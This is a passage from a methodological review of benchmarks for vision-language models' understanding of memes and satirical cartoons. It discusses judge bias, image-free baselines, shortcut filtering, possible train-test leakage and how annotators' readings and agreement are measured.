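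The answer fails on identities because it doesn't name the demon. The judges' instructions rule out generic descriptions, even ones that could fit only a single character. The answer also fails on knowledge because it leaves out the sixteenth-century novel the game is based on, although a player could enjoy the meme without having heard of it. The overall score is zero, the same as for a completely unrelated answer.

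The strict rule on names keeps a model from getting credit for a guess such as "a warrior from a video game". Because Wang and colleagues report the four parts separately, a reader can still see that a model understood the joke even if it missed the name. In the overall success rate, however, a missing name counts the same as a complete misunderstanding.

### A contestant among the judges

Gemini-3.1-Pro turned the human explanations into checklists, served as one of the two judges, and ranked first among the 26 models. A model judge may favour its own answers, even when they are anonymous, because their wording or choice of details is close to what it would produce itself. Wang and colleagues reply that the choice of judge makes little difference to the ranking. When each judge grades alone, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.99, and Gemini comes first in both.

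The scores from GPT-5.1 alone are the strongest evidence against simple favouritism. GPT-5.1 gave Gemini 72.7%, ten points more than Gemini gave itself. Gemini's first place doesn't depend on its own scores, because it led GPT-5.6-Sol, the best model from another company, by 18 points when GPT-5.1 was the judge and by 20 when Gemini was.

The correlation of 0.99 is less informative than it sounds. The models' success rates range from under 1% to about 60%, and any reasonable judge would put models that far apart in roughly the right order. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps, so if Gemini had scored itself ten points too high, it would still have come first and the correlation would be the same.

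In the individual scores, Gemini may also show a smaller bias, toward answers from its own family. Of the answers that GPT-5.1 passed, Gemini rejected 17% of its own and 15% of those from Gemini-3-Flash, another Google model. It rejected 26% of GPT-5.6-Sol's, 23% of Claude Opus 5's and 28% of those from Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese open model. But weaker models may simply produce more borderline answers. Gemini rejected 40% of the answers that GPT-5.1 passed from GPT-5.6-Luna, a much weaker model. To separate the two explanations, people would have to grade a few hundred of the disputed answers without knowing which model wrote them.

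Neither judge can correct a bias in the checklists. When Gemini divided up the human explanations, it influenced which details became requirements, and it may have favored the kinds of detail it tends to mention itself. GPT-5.1 would then reward those details too, so even perfect agreement between the two judges would not reveal the bias. Some of the annotations contain odd choices. One meme contrasts the 4 kilobytes of memory that took people to the Moon with the 8 gigabytes that struggle to run a browser tab. The identities listed for it are NASA and the two captions about memory, so a model can get most of them right by copying text from the picture.

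A cleaner design would keep the ranked models out of the grading. Wang and colleagues could have a model from a company with no entry in the ranking rebuild the checklists for a sample of memes, using the same human explanations, and check whether Gemini's lead shrinks.

### Readings the checklist leaves out

The judges accept different wordings of the required knowledge and reasoning, so a checklist avoids the main fault of ROUGE-L. But they may not accept a different interpretation. In one MemeBench item, the Avengers say that the villain Thanos has just wiped out half of all life, and "Plants:" appears above a puppet glancing awkwardly to the side. According to the annotation, the meme mocks a plot hole in the film. The plants seem to have survived and are keeping quiet about it.

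Another reader might think that half the plants did vanish and nobody noticed, so the joke is on people who forget that plants are alive. That reading fits the words and the puppet reasonably well, but an answer that gave it would fail the reasoning part because the checklist requires a mention of the plot hole. The judges can't tell from the annotation whether its author rejected this second reading or never thought of it.

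This kind of conflict seems to be less common than omission. Two people each explained 150 of the memes without seeing the references. Only three memes produced a material conflict, yet the answers succeeded on the checklists just 83% of the time. If that figure covers all 300 answers, about 51 failed, and at most six of those could have involved a conflicting reading. Unless the judges made a mistake, nearly all the others came from people who shared the reference's core interpretation but left something out.

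So a checklist can penalise a valid reading, but more often it penalises an incomplete account of the expected one. A benchmark could reduce both problems by marking each entry as essential or optional, and by letting judges refer a plausible but unlisted interpretation to a person. If the person accepted it, the benchmark would need a second checklist for that meme.

Extra statements cause the opposite problem. MemeBench's core instructions tell judges to check that each required entry is present, but don't tell them to deduct marks for false or contradictory additions. A model could therefore pass by offering both readings of the Thanos meme, or by listing several possible characters including the right one.

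### When longer answers get better marks

*MetaphorStar* reports a case in which this may have happened with another model judge. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce 984 chains of reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7, each of which described an image, analysed its meaning and answered a true-false question. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own reasoning and got a reward for a correct answer in the right format. GPT-4o graded the open answers.

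| Training | True-false | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 46% | 2.34 |
| Written-out reasoning | 42% | 28% | 3.34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 70% | 74% | 3.22 |
| Written-out reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 56% | 28% | 3.66 |

Training on written-out reasoning cut the multiple-choice score from 46% to 28% but raised the mark for open answers by one point. The test has only 50 images, so the fall amounts to nine images and could partly be chance. The difference between the last two rows is too large to be chance, since the model with the best mark for its explanations picked the right meaning 28% of the time, while a model with a lower mark picked it 74% of the time.

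The researchers' explanation is that the judge, GPT-4o, wrongly treated length as a sign of depth. They say the models trained on Claude's reasoning write long, well-organised answers that mix several viewpoints, some of them contradictory, and that GPT-4o scores this as thoroughness. The model trained only by reinforcement learning writes shorter, more accurate answers and loses marks for it. They also found that the fine-tuned models' word choices are much more predictable than the original model's, which is consistent with imitating a style. This evidence is indirect, because predictability doesn't measure length or contradiction.

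The fine-tuned model may instead have learned to explain images better, since its examples came from a stronger model. Its multiple-choice score may have collapsed for a different reason, such as a habit of answering "true" or "false" when the question asks for a letter. An earlier study found 96.5% consistency between GPT-4o's marks and people's on this test, but a judge can agree with people about most models and still overrate one unusual style.

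A few experiments could separate these explanations. The most direct is to have people grade the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. If they also preferred the fine-tuned model, the verbosity explanation would be less likely. Another is to shorten every answer to the same length, keeping its main claim, and have GPT-4o grade them again. The researchers could also add a second, incompatible reading to the concise answers, which should raise their marks if GPT-4o rewards a mixture of viewpoints. Counting the unreadable multiple-choice answers would show how much of the fall to 28% came from formatting.

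The outcome matters for the paper's other results too. MetaphorStar-32B beat Gemini 3 Pro on open answers, 3.94 to 3.82, and the researchers present this as the best result in the field. GPT-4o also graded these answers. If its bias toward long answers can add a full point, a lead of 0.12 is too small to show which model explains images better.

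## How models can answer correctly without reading the image

If a question is about an editorial cartoon, people can often guess without seeing it that the right answer is an accusation against a politician, and so can models. A cue like this is called a shortcut because it leads to the right answer without the ability the question is meant to test, which here is working out a non-literal meaning from an image. Researchers usually look for shortcuts with an image-free baseline, which is a model's score when given the question and options but not the image.

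### Shortcuts and background knowledge

Understanding the plastic-plant cartoon requires knowing that politicians promise reforms and that watering plastic is pointless, so a model can reasonably rely on background knowledge, but its answer should also depend on the picture. If an artist redrew the cartoon with a living plant and a healthy garden, a reader who had combined knowledge with the drawing would change their answer, while a model that had assumed that cartoons attack politicians would give the same answer as before.

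Some multiple-choice questions give away the answer in their options. If the correct option is usually the longest, or usually (b), a model can pick it without understanding the image. A question about the plastic-plant cartoon would have this flaw if three options were four words long and the correct one was a careful sentence about sham reform. A model can also rely on the expectation that satire criticises. If three options praise the politician and one attacks him, a model that knows editorial cartoons are usually critical can choose the attack without seeing the cartoon.

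An image-free baseline can detect both of these, but it misses shortcuts that depend on having the image, such as reading text printed in it. If the cartoon had the caption "All show and no reform", a model could find the answer in the caption without using the drawing. Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose of the test. Reading the words is part of understanding a meme, but an item about visual metaphor fails its purpose if the words give the answer. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked every clip in *AVMeme Exam*, a test on internet videos and sounds, for on-screen text that gives away the answer, and withheld the picture where they found such text.

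In topic matching, a model picks the option that mentions what it sees. If only one option relates to the image's subject, such as gardens or politics, recognising that subject is enough. A model may also remember an image along with its published explanation, as it could with Franklin's snake cartoon. A historian might remember it too, so the item would still fairly test knowledge, but not interpretation.

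### Does a correct answer without the image make an item invalid?

Researchers often discard items that a model answers correctly without the image. The reasoning behind this goes roughly as follows:

1. The item should test whether a model can work out an image's meaning.
2. A model answered it correctly without the image.
3. If a model can answer correctly without the image, the question and options give the answer away.
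4. If they give the answer away, a correct answer is no evidence of understanding the image.
5. The item is therefore invalid, and the benchmark should drop it.

One correct answer doesn't show that a model can answer reliably. A model that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a lucky guess looks the same as an answer based on a real cue.

The answer options can also contain cues that help a model guess correctly. Suppose a model that understands the image always answers correctly, and one that doesn't is right with probability *g*. A correct answer is then 1/*g* times as likely from a model that understands as from one that doesn't. With four options and no cues, *g* is 0.25 and the ratio is 4. A cue that raises *g* to 0.6 lowers the ratio to about 1.7. A correct answer stops being evidence of understanding only when *g* reaches 1, so a benchmark could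 keep a partly guessable item and give it less weight.

Dropping every guessable item would also damage a benchmark's coverage. Most political cartoons criticise someone. If researchers discarded the ones where a model could guess this, far too large a share of the remaining cartoons would praise their subjects.

Testing each item repeatedly removes much of the effect of lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers a four-option item 20 times without the image, with the options in a new order each time, and the researchers flag the item if the model is right at least nine times. If the attempts are independent, an item that the model can only guess at has a 4% chance of being flagged, and an item that it can answer 60% of the time has a 94% chance. Real attempts are less independent, because a model biased toward the wording of one option will keep choosing it. Using several unrelated models reduces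 this problem.

The share of questions flagged as answerable without the image depends heavily on how researchers combine the models' results. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a rule that flags a question if any model answers it correctly without the image. Under this rule, five random guessers would flag 76% of sound four-option questions (1 − 0.75⁵). When the rule was applied to 4,751 questions, at least one of five models was right on 2,190 of them, or 46%. With one model left out, the figure was between 38% and 46%, depending on the model. Some of those questions have no options, which makes a lucky guess much less likely, so the 46% can't be compared directly with the 76%.

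Jiang and colleagues used a much stricter rule. They flagged a question only if three text-only models all answered it correctly, which would happen on 1.6% of four-option questions by random guessing. This removed 186 of 1,032 questions, or 18%. The models individually scored 34.7%, 37.9% and 40.9%, so all three would have been right on about 5% of questions if their successes were unrelated. The models therefore seem to have been responding to the same cues. One such cue is fame. Jiang and colleagues found that if John Williams is among the composers listed, models typically choose him however the question is phrased.

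After the removal, the three models' scores fell to between 20.4% and 27.9%. The scores had to fall, because all three models had answered the removed questions correctly, but Jiang and colleagues take the drop as a sign of a better test. Testing models not used in the filtering would give a fairer estimate of how guessable the remaining questions are.

### MemeQA's image-free filter

For MemeQA, a test of 9,031 questions about memes, Nguyen and colleagues took the questions that had passed human checking and gave them, without the memes, to one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model had one attempt at each question, and they removed the 30% it answered correctly.

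Guessing alone would have removed about 18%. The final dataset has 3,565 questions with 16 possible answers, 4,849 with four and 617 with three. A random guesser would expect to get 3,565/16 + 4,849/4 + 617/3, or about 1,641, of the 9,031 right. (The true figure for the questions before filtering may be slightly different, because the paper gives counts by type only for the final set.)

About 12,900 questions must have gone into the filter. Suppose Llama could answer the flawed ones 60% of the time and guessed at random on the sound ones. For the filter to remove 30% of all the questions, about 3,700 would have to be flawed. The filter would remove 2,200 of these and leave 1,500 in the benchmark. It would also remove nearly 1,700 sound questions that Llama had guessed correctly. Even if Llama could answer every flawed question, about half of the questions the filter removed would be sound.

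This simple model probably overstates the role of luck. Nguyen and colleagues also tested six models on the removed questions with the memes included, and the models scored much higher on these than on the questions that were kept. When filling a gap in a sentence about a meme's intent, GPT-4o was right on 92.2% of the removed questions and 68.3% of the kept ones. If half of the removed questions had been ordinary ones that Llama answered correctly by luck, GPT-4o would have scored at most about 84% on the removed set. By the same reasoning, luck accounts for no more than about a quarter of the removals of this question type.

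Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the filter removed the right questions, but some of those questions may have been easy without being flawed. When the correct answer is also the most plausible one, a model will tend to choose it with or without the meme, and many good memes make a plausible point.

Llama may have been relying on a habit of answering "negative" to the sentiment questions, which ask whether a meme is positive, negative or neutral towards a named target. The six models scored between 83.5% and 98.6% on the sentiment questions that were removed, but only 42.0% to 63.9% on those that remained. A shared habit of answering "negative" would produce this gap. Filtering with Llama would remove many questions whose correct answer is "negative", and other models with the same habit would then do badly on the rest, where positive and neutral answers had become unusually common. The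 paper doesn't break down the answers by label, so this explanation is unconfirmed. If it is right, the remaining questions expose the habit well but make models look worse at judging typical memes than they are.

Llama had also written many of the wrong options during adversarial filtering, so it could not independently test whether they gave the answer away. A different model might find cues that Llama missed. Testing Llama again would not help, since it got every remaining question wrong the first time.

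### The "none of the above" test

Nguyen and colleagues made a second version of MemeQA in which "none of the above" replaced the correct answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong option in the rest. Sentiment questions kept their three fixed labels. A program that always picked "none of the above" would get about 25% of the altered four-option questions right, the same as random guessing.

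These are the results for Qwen2-VL after training on MemeQA's questions:

| What "none of the above" replaced | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| The correct option, single-answer questions | 95.9% | 67.6% |
| A wrong option, single-answer questions | 77.3% | 77.2% |
| The correct option, multiple-answer questions | 97.2% | 79.1% |
| A wrong option, multiple-answer questions | 54.9% | 54.7% |

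The 28-point fall in the first row suggests that the model often chooses a wrong option when the right one is missing. In one case it chose an answer with the right target, Bernie Sanders's supporters, but the wrong attitude towards them.

Even before the change, the model scored 19 points higher on the single-answer questions that would lose their correct option than on the rest. On multiple-answer questions, the gap was 42 points. This is strange, because the model should have done about equally well on both groups if Nguyen and colleagues chose at random which quarter of the questions to alter.

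The sentiment questions may account for about three points of the single-answer gap. The model got only 59.2% of them right, and because they were never altered, they could lower only the comparison group's score. The rest of the gap is too large to be chance. On the four types of single-answer question that could be altered, the trained model averaged about 85%, and its best type reached 87.7%. A random quarter of these test questions would be about 240, with a standard error of a little over two points, so a score of 95.9% is more than four standard errors above that average. Sentiment questions can't explain the multiple-answer gap, since every type of multiple-answer question could be altered.

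The paper doesn't mention the discrepancy. Perhaps the selection favoured easier questions, or the table groups them in a way the text doesn't describe. If questions the model had answered correctly were more likely to be in the altered group, its score there would have fallen somewhat under almost any change, because some of those correct answers were lucky. This makes the 28 points a doubtful measure of how often the model accepts a wrong option. The direction of the effect is more certain, because the group that started 19 points ahead finished 10 points behind.

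The new option also makes some multiple-answer questions easier. When it appears, only eight of the 16 possible answers make sense, because choosing it rules out the other options. The chance of guessing correctly therefore doubles to 12.5%. This may help explain why GPT-4o's average rose from 59.6% to 61.6% on the version meant to be harder, while people's average fell from 81.9% to 80.0%.

#### A bias against cautious wording

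In one MemeQA question, all four options were correct background facts, but the trained Qwen2-VL left out those with the more cautious wording.

The model's general bias against cautious wording is an odd shortcut to learn, because if such wording was more common among correct options, training should have taught the model to prefer it. Llama's confident distractors may have resembled statements that Qwen2-VL already treated as factual. But Nguyen and colleagues found the bias by reading 30 wrong answers of each type, and they couldn't tell from errors alone how often the model correctly accepted a cautious option. A better test would be to rewrite each option in both a cautious and a confident style and see whether the model's choice changes.

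### Image-free results on figurative benchmarks

*VAGUE*, by Nam, Ahn and colleagues, is the best recent comparison. It pairs 1,677 photographs and film stills with sarcastic, humorous or idiomatic remarks. In one example, a speaker looks at a dim dining table and asks whether someone forgot to pay the electricity bill. The model has to choose what the speaker wants, which is for someone to adjust the lamp. One wrong option is based on a literal reading of the remark (check for billing errors), another involves an object that isn't in the image (open the curtains), and the third fits a different scene (check the candle). The task is only partly like interpreting a cartoon, because the non-literal meaning is in the remark and the picture makes that meaning clear.

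These are the scores on the film stills, where chance is 25%:

| | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29.6% | 74.2% |
| InternVL-2.5-26B | 21.2% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1% | 46.8% |

Nam and colleagues cite models' low scores without the image as evidence that the benchmark requires vision. The results for most of the open models support this, but GPT-4o and Gemini scored far above chance without the image. A model that understands sarcasm can reject the billing errors without seeing the table, leaving three options to choose from. GPT-4o may also have recognised its own style, because it wrote the remarks and the options, which people then rated and filtered. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini did nearly as well.

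Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored well below chance without the image, probably because it tended to choose the literal option. On items like this, the image-free baseline depends as much on the distractors as on any cue to the right answer. It also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 9 points above GPT-4o with the image but 17 points below it without the image, so a benchmark needs an image-free baseline for each model it ranks.

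*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested only six open models without the image. Those models scored 34 to 61 points lower on the basic form of its questions when the image was removed, which suggests they were using it to answer. Given the results in VAGUE, this is weaker evidence about the commercial models, which the paper didn't test without the image.

How much a meme's image matters depends on the task. Zhou and colleagues found that a meme's words alone were nearly enough to label irony. In *MemeReaCon* (2025), which tests memes together with the posts they appear in, removing the image lowered Qwen2.5-VL's performance on one task by 34%, while removing the text lowered it by 12%. Replacing the meme with a random image lowered Qwen2.5-VL's performance by 32%, about as much as removing the image, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 12%. Gemini may have relied more on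 the post, or it may have detected that the image was irrelevant and ignored it.

#### How the prompt changes the baseline

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on six general and medical benchmarks, none of which tested figurative meaning. Without any images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. They often described images they had not been given and reasoned from those descriptions.

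Lucky guesses inflate the share of its accuracy that a model keeps without the image. On a four-option test, a model that scores 35% with the image and guesses at random without it would keep 71% of its accuracy. GPT-4o also keeps 71% on VAGUE's film stills. Subtracting the 25% expected from chance from both scores lowers its share to 53%, so about half of its advantage over guessing would remain without the image.

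Asadi and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped markedly when they told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess. An image-free baseline that uses only this kind of prompt may therefore miss cues that the model uses in the real test. Running both versions of the prompt takes little extra work, and the higher score is the safer estimate of how well the model can do from the text alone.

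#### When a rough look is enough

A benchmark can also pass an image-free check even though models need little more than a rough impression of its images. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) studied tests of literal vision, including one that asks whether a particular object is in a photograph. Without the image, all the models fell to near chance. Yet two of them lost only about 3% of their accuracy on that test when the researchers deleted three quarters of the data the model receives from the image.

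The researchers then replaced the object in each photograph with an unrelated one. The correct answer was now always "no", but six models still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time. A model that sees a baseball field, for example, can report a glove that is no longer there. Models could make the same mistake on a satirical item. A model that sees a suit, a watering can and a dead garden might guess that the cartoon accuses the man of neglect, without noticing that the plant is plastic.

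### Remedies and their limits

#### Pairs that flip the label

Hateful Memes, published by Kiela and colleagues in 2020, addresses shortcuts by adding harmless versions of hateful memes, made by changing either the words or the image and keeping the other. The same method would work for satire. For example, the invented caption "A minister who always listens" is sincere above a photograph of a crowded public meeting and satirical above one of the minister wearing earplugs. A program that reads only the caption gives the same answer both times, so it scores 50% on such pairs, or zero if the benchmark gives credit only when both answers are right. Liang and colleagues cite the Hateful Memes challenge as showing that neither the words nor the image alone is reliable for detecting hate that arises from their combination.

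The two images in a pair need to differ in a detail that changes the meaning. A model can easily tell a picture of earplugs from one of a public meeting, and it could learn to associate earplugs with satire without understanding the joke. A closer pair would be identical except for whether the minister is wearing earplugs. Such pairs are harder to make for cartoons, because the meaning may depend on several parts of the drawing and an edited version may look artificial.

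#### Cleaning the data

*MMSD 2.0* (2023) is a revised dataset of sarcastic and non-sarcastic Twitter posts. In the original version, a model could often recognise sarcasm from hashtags and words standing for emoji, without using the image. *MMSD 2.0* removes these cues and adds new human labels for posts whose original labels were unreliable. These changes fix separate problems, because a dataset can be labelled correctly and still contain misleading cues.

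Cleaning a dataset can only remove the cues that somebody has noticed. A model might still learn that complaints about trains and Mondays tend to be sarcastic. That pattern partly reflects how people post online, so removing every pattern like it would make the posts less typical. A baseline given only the text of the cleaned data would show how well a model can still answer without the image.

#### Swapped images

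Giving a model the wrong picture tests whether its answer depends on the right one. If it explains the plastic-plant cartoon correctly when given a photograph of a harbour, the explanation came from something other than the cartoon. But an obviously unrelated picture may make a model fall back on the text, which it wouldn't do in the normal test. A small edit, such as turning the plastic plant into a living one, is more informative because the image still looks relevant. The edited cartoon also has a definite correct answer.

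A model may fail such a test even if it can see the change. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill a gap in a sentence about women playing a sport on a beach. The picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, but a model may answer "volleyball" because it fits the sentence. When four models kept a wrong answer suggested by the text, they could still confirm that the correct object or activity was in the picture 64% to 93% of the time. They were much worse at rejecting the tempting alternative, scoring 16% to 30%. Similarly, a model could recognise plastic leaves when asked about them and still praise the politician's patient work.

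#### Shuffled options

Changing the order of the options prevents a model from benefiting from a preference for one position. *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?* (2025) did this for 1,268 five-option questions about Chinese internet memes, which were phrases instead of images. Each model answered each question five times, and the majority answer counted. The researchers repeated this with the options in four other orders and averaged the five scores.

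If the options are shuffled enough times, a model that always chooses the first one will average about 20%, which is chance. The average doesn't show how consistent the model is, so a benchmark could also report how often the model answers a question correctly in every order. Shuffling doesn't stop a model from choosing an option for its length or wording, because those stay the same in any position.

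#### Private test sets

Keeping the test private makes it harder for models to learn its answers in training. Asadi and colleagues found that just naming the dataset in the prompt raised models' accuracy. They attribute this to models having learned the datasets' patterns and some leaked test questions. They call for private benchmarks without cues in the text.

Keeping test questions private wouldn't be enough to stop models from answering without the image. In another experiment, the same researchers trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they tested, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned patterns linking the benchmark's questions to their answers, and the held-out questions followed the same patterns. A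 private set of satire questions would have the same weakness if its writers had the same habits as the writers of a public set.

Outsiders also can't check the answer key of a private test, which is a serious problem when readers can disagree about what a cartoon means. Publishing part of the test and keeping a comparable part private is a reasonable compromise. If a model does much better on the public part, contamination is a likely reason. Testing a commercial model still requires sending the private images to the company that runs it, so researchers need the company to agree not to train on those images.

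### Could MetaphorStar's training images be in its test?

Leakage can also happen within a single project, when the same picture is in both the training and test data. *MetaphorStar* may have this problem, because its total of 1,434 images (1,384 for training and 50 for testing) matches the number of questions in II-Bench.

The researchers seem to have counted question entries as images. The image counts by domain in the paper's appendix add up to 1,222, the actual number of images in II-Bench. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 for an average of five to ten statements per image. The 14,099 statements average 9.8 per entry, which fits that range, but 11.5 per distinct image, which exceeds it. GPT-4.1 probably processed some images two or three times.

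If so, removing 50 of the 1,434 entries leaves exactly the 1,384 in the training set. Splitting by picture would have removed every entry for each test picture, leaving fewer than 1,384 unless each of the 50 pictures had only one question. Some test pictures may therefore also appear in the training set, even though no entry is in both.

The overlap between training and test images could be large. II-Bench has 212 more questions than images and at most three questions per image, so between 318 and 424 entries (22% to 30% of the total) share their image with another entry. If the researchers had drawn the 50 test entries at random, about 11 to 15 of them would have had a matching image in the full training set. They chose the test images by hand, so the real number could be much lower or higher.

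The leading results would mostly hold despite such an overlap. The researchers trained their main models on a subset of 100 images, only about one of which would be expected to appear in the test. (One table lists 1,000 images, but that appears to refer to the subset's 984 statements.) The 84% score of the 7B model trained on the full set is more doubtful. That model beat the version trained on the subset by 14 points, or seven images, which is fewer than the 11 to 15 that might overlap. Training on ten or so other statements about a picture would give a model a large advantage when it was tested on that picture.

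The researchers have released the data, so anyone can check for overlap by comparing the image files in the two sets. If some match, retraining the model without those pictures would show how much of the 14-point gain remains.

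## Deciding which reading counts as correct

A model can avoid every shortcut and still lose marks because the answer key is wrong, or is right only for some readers. Anyone can check the number of dogs in a photograph by counting them. The point of a cartoon is harder to check because it depends on what its maker meant and on what readers take from it, and the two don't always match.

### Four standards for the answer key

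The key could record what the image's maker intended to convey. This question usually has a definite answer, but researchers can rarely ask the cartoonist, and a meme may have no single maker. One person may have taken the photograph, another added the words, and a third posted the result, perhaps to mock it. *MemeReaCon* tests models on what the person who posted a meme on Reddit intended. Its opening example is a meme about knowing the difference between a "stack" and a "heap", which are technical terms on a programming forum but ordinary words for a pile elsewhere. A model that gets the post along with the meme can work out which sense applies. However, annotators inferred the intentions in the key from the posts instead of asking the people who wrote them.

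The majority reading is what most of the people asked take the image to mean. It is easy to measure, but it depends on who is asked. An expert who knows the politics, the period or the meme community can catch allusions that most people miss, but sometimes also finds meanings that neither the artist nor the audience had in mind.

Researchers can also use the reading of an audience they name in advance, such as subscribers to the newspaper in the week it printed the cartoon. They ask a sample of that audience what the cartoon means. This differs from the majority reading mainly in that the researchers choose the readers instead of accepting whoever signs up to annotate.

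Suppose the cartoonist drew the plastic-plant cartoon to attack a sham reform. The politician's opponents see this at once. Some of his supporters also see the attack and think it unfair, but others read the drawing as a tribute to a man who keeps watering when everything around him has died. In a region with water shortages, many readers think the cartoon is about drought and shows the politician wasting water on an ornament.

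| Standard | Sham reform | Tribute to persistence | Waste in a drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's intention | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Majority reading | Correct in most samples | Correct if most of the people asked are admirers who see a tribute | Correct if most of the people asked live with the drought |
| Expert's reading | Correct | Wrong, because the plant is plastic | Wrong, unless "reform" refers to water policy |
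| Stated audience: the newspaper's subscribers | Correct, if they know about the reform | Wrong, unless most of them admire him | Wrong, unless the paper serves the dry region |

Supporters who see the attack and resent it have no separate column, because they read the cartoon the same way opponents do. Their answer would differ only if they were asked whether the cartoon is fair.

The drought reading explains the watering can and the dying garden, and even the label if the government has just changed its water policy. But a researcher who judges readings by the maker's intention has to mark it wrong, even if nearly every local reader would give it.

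### Why annotators disagree

When two annotators disagree about the cartoon, one of them may have made a mistake, such as not noticing that the leaves are plastic. A second look usually fixes this, and so does adding annotators, because careless mistakes tend to differ from person to person.

Adding annotators doesn't help if the image is ambiguous. If the copy is too small to show whether the leaves are glossy, ten annotators will be as divided as two. The researchers could find a better copy, supply the date and the newspaper, accept both answers, or drop the image.

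A majority vote can select the wrong reading when most annotators lack the cultural knowledge an image relies on. Suppose a cartoon alludes to a slogan about "green shoots" that only one of three annotators has heard. The other two will outvote that annotator. The remedy is to recruit annotators who know the context, or to give all of them a note explaining it.

People with the same information can still disagree because their values differ. A supporter and an opponent may agree about what every object in the drawing stands for but disagree about whether it is offensive. Neither has made a mistake that better training could correct, so the researchers should record who gave which answer, or ask only what attitude the cartoonist takes.

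Researchers can often tell these causes apart by giving annotators more information and asking again. If someone changes their answer after a hint to look at the leaves, their first answer was an error. If they change it after learning about the slogan, they lacked knowledge. Disagreement that remains and follows party lines probably comes from values, while disagreement that remains without any pattern suggests that the image is ambiguous.

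Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, makes a similar division. She argues that researchers can reduce disagreement caused by overlapping categories, poor images, badly designed tasks and differences in competence, but she considers disagreement that follows people's political or social identity irreducible. She adds that the boundary is gradual and that a single set of answers often contains both kinds. Badly designed tasks are a particular danger with satire. An annotator asked for the "tone" of the plastic-plant cartoon may not know whether to describe the cartoonist's attitude or their own reaction.

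### Measuring agreement

Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure that Wang and colleagues used to check their model judges, is also a common measure of agreement between annotators.

Suppose two annotators sort 100 images. They agree on 80, and each calls 80 of them satirical:

| | B: satirical | B: not satirical |
|---|---|---|
| A: satirical | 70 | 10 |
| A: not satirical | 10 | 10 |

Two annotators might each label 80% of the images "satirical" and agree with each other on 80% of the images. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, both would have said "satirical" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "not satirical" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

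That is low for annotators who agree on 80% of the images. The reason is that B agrees with A on only 10 of the 20 images that A considers not satirical (bottom row). If each annotator had called half of the images satirical, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Kappas from datasets with very different mixes of labels are therefore hard to compare.

With three or more annotators, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which is based on the share of annotator pairs that agree on each image. If two of three annotators say "satirical" and the third disagrees, one pair in three agrees. The average of this share over all images is the observed agreement. The agreement expected by chance is the sum of the squared shares of each label in the dataset.

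In *MemeReaCon*, six annotators all labelled the same 500 memes, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.75 to 0.88. Agreement was highest on the meme's layout, such as whether it is a comic. It was 0.86 on whether the post explains the meme or the meme illustrates the post, 0.81 on the poster's intent, and 0.79 on the connections between post, meme and comments. It was lowest on the top comment, where annotators had to judge the comment's stance and whether the commenter meant what they wrote, which includes spotting sarcasm.

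These values are high, but the guidelines gave annotators few options: two relationships between a post and a meme, and three stances for a comment (support, deny or extend). The annotators were all PhD students who knew internet culture, and they practised on 200 samples. The 0.86 is therefore evidence that similar people with the same training can apply a two-way distinction consistently, but not that the distinction fits every meme. If the post and the meme each supply half of the joke, the annotators still have to choose one label, and they may all have learned to choose the same one.

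The kappa values for intent and connections are harder to interpret. Kappa requires categories, but the dataset records both as free text, averaging 17 words for intents and 75 for connections. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers compared these texts, and it acknowledges that annotators were less consistent about connections in some cases.

### Choosing one dominant reading

Some teams' guidelines include a rule for ambiguous images. For *BanglaMemeX*, Sakib, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had three linguistics students at the University of Dhaka label 3,000 Bangla memes for humour, sarcasm, offensiveness, motivational intent and overall sentiment. The students gave each meme one label in each category, based on what its creator seemed to intend, not on whether they agreed with it. If a meme had several plausible readings, they chose the one that common Bangla cultural understanding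 best supported. A majority vote settled most disagreements, and when all three students chose different labels, they discussed the meme.

This rule starts with the maker's intention and turns to an audience's reading when the intention is unclear. That is a practical compromise, but it works against jokes that only a minority is supposed to get. The "common understanding" is also judged by three people aged 21 to 24, all studying the same subject at the same university.

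In one of the paper's examples, a meme claims that reciting Ayatul Kursi, a verse of the Quran, wards off the spirit that causes sleep paralysis. The answer key labels the meme "very positive" because it offers comfort and protection, but a less religious reader might take it as a joke about superstition. "Very positive" has the lowest Fleiss' kappa of all the labels, at 0.60, though it applies to only 30 memes, so a few disagreements could have lowered the kappa considerably.

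### Checking the key with new readers

Another way to test an answer key is to ask someone new to interpret the same image. Nguyen and colleagues did this for MemeQA with one new annotator per question and kept the 88% of questions on which that person agreed with the key.

One person's agreement is fairly weak evidence that an answer key is sound. The researchers kept 88% of the original questions. That would happen if 90% of the questions had a sound key, and the new annotators chose the expected answer 95% of the time when the key was sound and 25% of the time when it wasn't (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.88). In that case, about 3% of the kept questions would have an unsound key, and more than a third of the discarded ones would have a sound key. The researchers would have kept more questions with unsound keys if the new annotators tended to share the original annotators' misunderstandings.

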